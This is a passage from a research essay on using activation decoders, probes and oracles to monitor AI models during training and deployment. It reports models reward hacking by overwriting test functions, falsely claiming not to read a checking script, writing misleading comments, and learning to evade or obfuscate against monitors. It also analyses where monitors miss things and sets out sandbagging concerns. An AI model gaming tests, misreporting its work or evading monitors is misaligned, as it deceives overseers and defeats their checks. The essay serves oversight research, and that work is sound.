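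The same group then tried a task that the model could finish only by tampering with a checking script or reading the answer stored in it. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the model almost stopped using it in its reasoning too, although it continued to read the variable of that name. Using a language model to penalise any mention in the output of reading the script had a similar effect. The model then often claimed that it couldn't read the script while reading it in the same turn. Its pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty, which might mean that hiding reduces performance. However, one run that was four times as long reached 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs, while its reasoning hardly mentioned the script.

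This effect, called feedback spillover, has at least two plausible causes. One is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. The other is that the answer follows from the reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely, and the reward then reinforces both. Using separate models for the reasoning and the answer sometimes kept the word "detector" in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot between runs.

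Nobody seems to have measured how spillover affects decoders, but it could make them less useful even if the model never learns to hide anything from them. A decoder that reads activations at chain-of-thought tokens may detect cheating there because the model is writing about it. If the model stops writing about it, the same information may be present at fewer positions, or only when the model acts.

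Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning. OpenAI told models to change their reasoning in particular ways and measured how often they complied. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, the rate for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The test measured control on request, not under training, but a model with more control over its chain of thought probably needs less training to make it look innocent.

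### Penalties or screening

When a detector flags an answer, developers can remove it from training instead of penalizing it, so that it has no influence on the model. This screening seems less likely to teach the model to hide its activations, because a cheating answer that evades the detector gets no more reward than an unflagged honest one, but it also gives the model no incentive to avoid cheating.

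Researchers compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, using LeetCode programming problems. The prompt included the name of the function that would run the tests, and the model could overwrite that function with its own. Before training, the model almost never did this to get wrong code to pass. After 200 training steps without any countermeasure, it did so on 79% of problems.

With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced cheating to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Some cheating remained even though screening had removed every cheating answer, because the model could still overwrite the test function in answers that were also correct. Screening kept those answers, and the model became more likely to overwrite the function.

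Penalties also worked better than screening when the monitor was imperfect. The researchers ran each combination three times. With a probe as the monitor, one screened run learned to cheat and no penalised run did. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, two of the three screened runs learned to cheat, while the penalty still protected against it. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it was useful because it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating and most of its errors were false alarms. Both methods hurt coding performance more when the monitor was less accurate, though screening hurt it about 2.3 points less than penalties did at the same accuracy.

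The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet it prevented cheating entirely. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, the model learned to cheat in one run in three. The difference may be due to chance, since there were so few runs, or the probe may have reacted to early signs of cheating as well as to cheating itself. The researchers did not pass gradients through the probe, so the result fits the argument that a penalty puts no direct pressure on the activations.

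The failure with the 90% monitor shows how to choose the size of a penalty. A solution that passed earned 3.0 points for correctness and 0.5 for its format, and the penalty was 3.0. A cheat that the monitor missed therefore earned 3.5, and one that it caught earned 0.5. On average, cheating earned

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest solution that failed earned only 0.5, so training still favoured cheating on problems that the model couldn't solve. A penalty above about 3.3 would have removed this advantage, but it would also have further reduced the reward for correct answers that the monitor flagged by mistake.

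Some runs also showed signs of evasion. In runs that ended in cheating, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish. In one run with the language-model judge, answers became unusually long, and the judge was worse at judging long answers. In a run with the probe, the model seemed to add more comments, including misleading explanations of its code. This would be another obfuscated policy, but there were too few runs to tell whether the penalty caused it.

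### What changes when the detector is a decoder

*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that models could be trained to evade monitors that score individual tokens, sometimes including monitors not used in training. Monitors that considered the whole text remained effective. According to *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness et al., 2025) showed that a model trained to hide harmless concepts could also evade monitors it had never encountered. Without such training, only three of the ten models in the neurofeedback study could control their activations while the text stayed the same. *Can You Hide From a Natural Language Autoencoder?* describes two small, informal attempts to make an NLA's verbalizer give misleading descriptions.

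These stress tests show what models can do when the goal is evasion, while Taufeeque and colleagues studied training where the goal is to pass a coding test. This difference in goals may explain why activation monitors look fragile in some of this research but fairly durable in the Python experiments.

A decoder might be harder to evade than a probe because it has no single boundary between acceptable and unacceptable activations. Karvonen and colleagues built their oracle to answer arbitrary questions, so if a model evades one question, another may still expose it. But training requires a numerical reward, and if developers compute it by always asking the oracle "Is the model cheating?" and subtracting points for a yes, the oracle becomes something like a probe for that question. Its flexibility then helps only with questions that developers leave out of the reward.

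A decoder used in the reward could also be easier to influence through text than a probe. If a model adds a comment saying that its fixed return value is the intended solution, text inversion may lead the decoder to repeat the comment as a description of the model's reasoning. With an NLA, developers would also need a grader to score the descriptions, and the model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes as well as the decoder's.

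An NLA is easier to update after drift than a probe. When a model's representations change, developers need new examples that they know to be deceptive to retrain a deception probe. An NLA needs no labels, so they can retrain it on the changed model's activations alone. They can also use an NLA from before the drift to detect it. If that NLA reconstructs the new activations much less well than the old ones, something has changed, although developers can't tell from the error whether the change is related to deception.

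However, retraining a decoder takes a lot of compute. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained existing NLAs further on the differences between models' activations, but the compute required limited this to their two smallest models. Some of the models hid secret words. In one configuration, the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each secret word in the NLA's output that belonged to another model in the training set. Without this penalty, a decoder trained on a few known secrets could learn to guess them whichever model it was reading.

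Retraining also does not always restore what the decoder could read before. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes blind spots that came from extra training on a concept the original oracle could still name, which is a good reason to keep old decoders. The problem with an NLA is different because, as Denamganaï points out, its training never requires a description to rule out a similar but false account. After retraining, an NLA might reconstruct the changed activations well and still not distinguish a model that thinks returning a fixed value is legitimate from one that knows it is cheating.

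Comparing the trained model with the original would also be a useful test for decoders. Researchers could decode the trained model's activations on a cheating answer, then have the original model read the same answer and decode its activations too. If cheating appears only in the original model's decoded activations, the trained model's internals have changed. If it appears in neither, the decoder may be missing it because of how the answer is written, or because the decoder is generally poor at detecting cheating. A second decoder could help distinguish these explanations.

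### Pressure without a penalty

Developers can also influence a model by acting on a decoder's output. An NLA helped Anthropic find the faulty training data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer English prompts in other languages. The model never received a reward based on the NLA, but its output changed the data that later versions learned from.

Baker and colleagues describe how fixing the flaws that a monitor reveals could gradually favour hidden misbehaviour. During a frontier training run, they used their monitor to find flaws in the training environments and fixed only those it revealed. Suppose a model could exploit 100 flaws and the monitor exposes 90 of them. After the repairs, the monitor catches none of the remaining cheating, although the model has not learned to hide anything. Further training then rewards the ten exploits that the monitor can't see. They call this a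 very small pressure and had found no evidence of it in practice.

Choosing between versions of a model has a similar effect. If developers train eight versions and release the one with the fewest worrying descriptions from the decoder, they may pick the best-behaved model or the one the decoder reads worst. The pressure from one choice is weak, because picking one of eight conveys at most three bits of information, whereas a penalty scores every answer in a training run. The pressure would build up if developers repeated the choice at every checkpoint, or trained each new model on text from the last one they had chosen.

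The risk also depends on how developers check that a problem is fixed. For the foreign-language replies, they can count how often the model still answers in the wrong language. That count doesn't depend on the decoder, so a fix that only stopped the descriptions from mentioning Russian would fail the check. Such a measure is much harder to find for suspected scheming or awareness of evaluations. Developers may then be tempted to keep changing the training until the decoder's descriptions no longer mention the problem, which amounts to training against the decoder with people choosing the changes.

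Weak pressure can matter if training is long enough. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let graders see the chain of thought during parts of the training of several released models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers the possible effect on GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of those scored attempts, and the grader penalized only that, the penalty would affect just 1.5 in every 100,000 training attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, but multiplying its own numbers gives this one.) Even so, the review argues that frontier training is so large that the total pressure might exceed that in most published experiments.

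The model might then stop mentioning such goals, while its scores on general monitorability tests stayed the same. The review puts the chance of such an outcome at around 3%, and says that OpenAI's evidence reduces its concern by about 80%. But an auditor using a decoder would also hope to find rare remarks about a model's goals, and these may be among the easiest things to lose.

### Should decoders stay out of training?

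The main argument for training with detectors is that it can work. Penalties from a probe produced honest models in the Python experiments and prevented cheating in the LeetCode ones. A developer who has a good detector and refuses to train with it may release a model that misbehaves more. Detecting misbehaviour also has limited value if nobody can then remove it.

The argument for keeping decoders out of training is that a detector used in the reward no longer gives independent evidence about the resulting model. If the decoder's descriptions come out clean, the model may be honest, or it may have learned to produce activations that decode cleanly. Baker and colleagues make the same argument for leaving chains of thought out of the reward, which they say means accepting a "monitorability tax" of somewhat weaker models or more expensive inference. The argument is stronger for decoders if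 they are the backup for a chain of thought that overseers can no longer trust, because losing both to the same training run would leave very little to check the model with.

A compromise is to use probes, which take little compute, in training and keep decoders for audits. The audits would then be more independent of training than if one detector served both purposes, but not fully independent. The stress tests showed that evasion can carry over to unfamiliar monitors, and a written justification that lowers a probe's score might also mislead a decoder. Hidden tests of behaviour, like those for the Python problems, would still be needed to check whether the audit decoder had missed something.

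The same trade-off arises in training an NLA. One proposal is to have unrelated models paraphrase the verbalizer's descriptions before the reconstructor reads them, so that the two can't develop a private code based on wording. This would take little compute compared with the rest of the training, but it wouldn't stop codes in which a false statement stands for something else. Developers would also lose paraphrasing as an independent test, since they would have trained the NLA to pass it.

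The laboratories' stated rules apply to text. OpenAI says in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it has a policy against directly grading chains of thought while training reasoning models. It found it had broken the policy for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models, but not for GPT-5.5. It saw no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

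Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. These incidents suggest that a rule to keep decoders out of training would need automatic checks, like the system OpenAI used to find its own breaches. The rule would also be harder to define, because decoder output can reach training through graders, filtered data and the decisions of people who read it.

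No lab appears to have published an equivalent rule for activation decoders. OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. OpenAI already uses activation probes as a first screen for suspicious behaviour. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that in frontier reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to a language-model reviewer. The reason given is the probes' sensitivity, not a wish to protect them from training pressure.

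Outside assessors may provide some of the missing information. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight, and plans to publish a report. To learn whether the monitoring itself creates such an incentive, the assessors would need to know which detector readings influenced the reward, the data and the choice of checkpoints.

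## What would it take to use decoders as a second line of monitoring?

Overseers could use a decoder to audit a model before release or to monitor it in use. Auditors examine one model closely and can follow up a doubtful description with further experiments. Anthropic already uses NLAs in its audits. A monitor has to sort through a constant stream of transcripts, nearly all harmless. Decoding every transcript would take too much compute and raise too many false alarms, so overseers would have to choose what to decode.

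### Finding a hidden objective

The most complete test of a decoder in an audit uses the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Its training data included invented documents about a University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this.

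Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this model. In different conditions, the agent could talk to the model, search its training data, and examine its activations with an NLA or sparse autoencoders. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models; finding only the chocolate habit did not count. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand.

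Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, decoded the response and found a description of this as a known bias of reward models.

Agents that could search all the training data also won more often with an NLA. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. These agents beat the agents with all the data, who mostly searched the later stages of training because they expected the problem to be there. A decoder is therefore least useful when auditors can find the responsible data. In a real case, that data might be very rare or might not exist, so the results without training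 data are more relevant.

The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, as it would in an audit of a real model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. Some of the text about reward models may therefore have come from the verbalizer's memory and not from the activation. The researchers had also changed an earlier rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which seems reasonable but favours agents with an NLA.

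The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause, so an audit still needs other ways of finding odd behaviours.

A developer could compensate for the low success rate by repeating the audit. If each audit has a 12% chance of success and the audits are independent, 20 audits have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. But they would also produce about 18 unsuccessful reports, and outside an experiment the developer would have no known answer to check the reports against.

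Decoders may also add little when auditors want to know how a model would have behaved with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their changes to the method clearly helped. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about this, in which case auditors would have to run the edited prompt.

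### What decoding costs

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and its verbalizer is as large as the target model. Describing every token of a response therefore takes roughly 500 times as much compute as writing the response, ignoring prompt processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a practical limit of about ten thousand tokens, which is short for an AI agent's transcript. To use no more compute on decoding than on writing, a developer could decode one token in 500, or six positions in a 3,000-token response. The NLAs released for open models write about 130 tokens per activation, which would allow 23 positions.

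Training is a smaller obstacle for a large developer. The reinforcement learning stage of training an NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. A new version of a model may not need a new NLA. In the hidden-word test in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, verbalizers trained on the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in copies fine-tuned to hide it. The fine-tuning was light, so the result may not hold after long reinforcement learning.

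Activation oracles take less compute to run because they can answer a yes-or-no question about many activations in a single token, but the overseer has to know what to ask.

### Missed thoughts and false alarms

An overseer who can't afford to decode every position might sample some at random. As an illustration, suppose a model writes 3,000 tokens and its activations show a plan to delete a log file at only 20 of them. If the overseer decodes 50 random positions, the chance of including at least one of the 20 is

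$$1 - \binom{2980}{50} \Big/ \binom{3000}{50} \approx 0.29$$

The ratio is the chance that all 50 positions come from the 2,980 that don't show the plan. A 90% chance of catching the plan would take about 325 positions and more than 160,000 tokens of description. These figures assume that the decoder mentions the plan every time it reads one of the 20 activations that show it. If it mentions the plan only half the time, 50 samples catch it only about 15% of the time. Sparse sampling and unreliable decoding both apparently affected Anthropic's blackmail test, in which an NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read the text.

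False alarms matter more in monitoring than in audits because serious misbehaviour is presumably rare. In another invented example, 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad. The decoder detects 60% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 4% of the rest, the rate at which the NLA flagged ordinary Claude Code transcripts for evaluation awareness. The overseer receives 60 true flags and 3,996 false ones, and has to review about 68 transcripts for every bad one it finds. For half the flags to be true, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about 0.06%.

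Decoding more positions raises the false-flag rate if one suspicious description is enough to flag a transcript. If the 4% rate came from 50 descriptions, each with a small, independent chance of a false alarm, 325 descriptions would raise it to 23%. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so real errors probably cluster, and the true increase should be smaller. The overseer could require several suspicious descriptions before flagging a transcript, but would then miss more of the brief thoughts.

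### Choosing where to decode

Triage reduces compute and the number of false alarms. A probe or text monitor that takes little compute checks every transcript, and the decoder reads only the suspicious ones. To extend the example, suppose the first monitor selects 5,000 of the 100,000 transcripts, including 80 of the 100 bad ones. If the decoder's errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, it correctly flags 48 transcripts and wrongly flags about 197. About one flag in five is now correct, and decoding takes 95% less compute.

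The other 20 bad transcripts never reach the decoder. If the first monitor reads only text, these are probably the transcripts whose text reveals nothing, which the decoder was supposed to catch. Randomly checking the unselected transcripts wouldn't help much, since 1,000 of them would contain 0.2 bad ones on average. A probe is therefore a better first monitor for hidden reasoning than a text monitor. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 used probes first, and then a Claude investigator ran the NLA.

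The overseer also has to choose which positions in each transcript to decode. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* compared ways of doing this on 4.7 million descriptions from four open models. A language model judged whether each description was about the threat being monitored, such as an instruction that an attacker had inserted into the prompt. The most useful guide was usually the structure of the chat. A simple classifier used a token's place in the transcript and whether it belonged to the system message, a user message, the reply or the markers between them, without needing to run the target model.

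The table shows how often decoding 5% of the positions gave at least one relevant description, as a share of the success rate from decoding all of them.

| Dataset | Random positions | Positions chosen by chat structure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection, inserted instructions | 76.1% | 99.5% |
| Taboo models, hidden words | 59.4% | 95.8% |
| Tensor Trust, attempts to obtain an access code | 100% | 100% |
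| Liars' Bench, lies by the model | – | 81.3% |

Tensor Trust was easy because most of its positions gave a relevant description. Liars' Bench was harder because the evidence was spread across the conversation. A reader who wants a claim to recur might require three relevant descriptions, but this requirement lowered the classifier's score to 78.5% for inserted instructions and 56.8% for hidden words.

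These results depend on knowing what to look for, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of the same threat. Signals from the target model have a similar weakness, because the model tends to be more certain about its next token while reading an inserted instruction but less certain while withholding a word. An overseer who doesn't know which threat is present therefore can't tell whether to decode the certain positions or the uncertain ones. Even a relevant description may be false. The transcripts were also short, with medians between 74 and 264 tokens, while agents' transcripts are much longer and less regular.

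Another way to reduce compute is to decode the mean of the activations in a window of neighbouring positions, as Bazzani and Mossing did. With windows of 64 tokens, 47 descriptions would cover a whole 3,000-token response, using slightly less compute than sampling 50 positions. Whether this works depends on how long a thought lasts. When Qwen3-8B invented a result because a tool was broken, wider windows made the fabrication easier to detect until they extended beyond the invented passage. Hidden words became harder to recover as the window grew, because they showed up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. Training an NLA on averaged activations partly offset this loss. A plan that appears at 20 scattered positions would probably still be hard to find.

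### Decoding the monitor instead of the agent

A monitor may notice something suspicious and not report it. One research team therefore proposed decoding the monitor's activations while it reads an agent's transcript. The monitor can be a small model that already has an NLA, so the developer doesn't need to train one for the agent. The agent also can't directly control the monitor's activations, although it can influence them through what it writes.

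The team had Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters read coding transcripts from stronger models, some of which had cheated. They first decoded eight evenly spaced positions in each transcript. The descriptions mostly covered the local format, such as command-line output, and were nearly the same for a cheating run and an honest run on the same task. A classifier trained on the descriptions beat the monitor's own verdict on only one of the three datasets. A half-billion-parameter language model that read the same descriptions without further training did little better than chance.

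The results improved when the team asked the monitor whether the agent had cheated and decoded the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The trained classifier now beat the monitor's verdict on two datasets and roughly matched it on the third. Some of this gain may come from the classifier's labelled examples, which the monitor didn't have. A probe on the same activations did best overall, and the monitor's written chain of thought revealed more of the missed cheating than the NLA did. But the NLA revealed some cases that the chain of thought didn't, so combining the two could help.

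This method mainly extracts more information from a weak monitor. The monitor's activations contain its interpretation of the transcript, not the agent's reasoning. If an agent plans something in its own activations and nothing in the transcript points to it, decoding the monitor's activations can't reveal the plan.

### How oracles compare with other overseers

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight (2026)* compared an activation oracle with several alternatives on Qwen3.6-27B. The main alternative was an observer, a new role in the chat format that the researchers trained to answer questions about the assistant, such as how it would respond to a prompt or what trait a hidden system prompt had given it. They took the correct answers from the assistant's actual behaviour. The observer uses the assistant's weights and can access its whole context.

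The researchers tested each method on transcripts involving sycophancy, lies under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims about the assistant's actions or identity, and answers influenced by irrelevant values. The scores are average AUROCs.

| Overseer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
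| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Original assistant answering a follow-up question | 0.776 |

The oracle did slightly better than asking the assistant, but worse than a stronger model that only read the text. Denamganaï argues that access to activations can help only with claims the transcript leaves open, which may explain this result. If an assistant says it ran code but the transcript contains no tool call, a careful reader can spot the false claim without a decoder. The observer's largest gains were on sycophancy and irrelevant values, where the monitor has to judge whether something changed the assistant's answer.

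The observer's success doesn't prove that it can read hidden reasoning. Two larger models given the same training scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. But both scored well below the untrained transcript monitor, so they may have been poor monitors for other reasons. The observer could also have learned to predict the assistant's habits without using the assistant's internal states. Because the two share weights, training that makes the assistant deceptive might also affect the observer. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant.

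The comparison is limited to one model and to transcripts written without a chain of thought. It includes no NLA and no model with a hidden objective, and the test for cheating on coding tasks has only 40 cases. An average AUROC is also a poor measure of performance at the very low false-flag rates that monitoring needs. An oracle with a lower score could still be useful as a second line of monitoring if it caught cases that the transcript monitor missed.

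### What a safety case would need to show

Schulz proposes a safety case in which the developer shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning there. If the model reasons in vectors, the monitor has nothing to read unless something translates them. The translation doesn't have to cover everything the model computes, but it must cover enough that the model can't do the reasoning a catastrophe requires without being caught.

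A decoder can provide this assurance only if the dangerous reasoning must pass through the activations it reads. With continuous thoughts, the developer could remove or replace the vectors and check whether the model can still do the dangerous task. FLaRe solved many maths problems without any continuous thoughts, which shows that a model may be able to bypass them. In ordinary and looped models, the reasoning could happen at many layers and positions, so the developer would have to show that reading the chosen ones is enough.

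The developer would then have to measure how often the decoder catches dangerous reasoning, using test models whose hidden reasoning is known. If it catches all of 29 independent cases, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of cases like them. Showing with the same confidence that it catches at least 99% would take 299 cases, again with no misses. Building that many is feasible, but they also have to resemble the reasoning of the model under review, and nobody knows what that reasoning is.

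The test cases should include close alternatives, such as one model that considers sabotage and rejects it and another that goes on to plan it. Denamganaï's reconstructor did not clearly beat chance when two descriptions differed by a single false claim. A deployed monitor has a harder task because it gets only one description, with nothing to compare it to. Denamganaï recommends testing NLAs against false accounts that are as specific as the true one, and including such comparisons in their training.

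To show with 95% confidence that the false-flag rate is below 0.06%, the developer would also need about 5,000 harmless transcripts without a single false flag. The developer should also run both monitors on the same bad transcripts to see how much their misses overlap. If each misses 20% and their errors are independent, together they miss 4%, but if they miss the same transcripts, the decoder catches nothing new.

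A safety case also has to consider a model that tries to evade the decoder. For text monitors, Schulz recommends tests that give the model increasing help. The tester tells it about the monitor, suggests ways to hide its reasoning, gives it private space to plan, searches automatically for better strategies, and finally trains it to evade the monitor. If the safety case relies on monitoring after release, Schulz argues that the model must fail to evade the monitor even with all the help a prompt can provide, since it may come across such advice in use. The standard is lower if the monitor only has to work during testing before release, which makes a decoder easier to justify for audits. The training test should use a separate copy of the model so the released one doesn't learn to evade the decoder.

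Any of these tests could mislead the developer if the model deliberately underperforms. As of October 2025, Schulz knew of proposed ways to prevent this but none that experiments had validated. A readable chain of thought might reveal the model's plan to underperform. If there isn't one, the developer might have to look for such a plan with the decoder, and would then be relying on the decoder before the tests had shown that it works.
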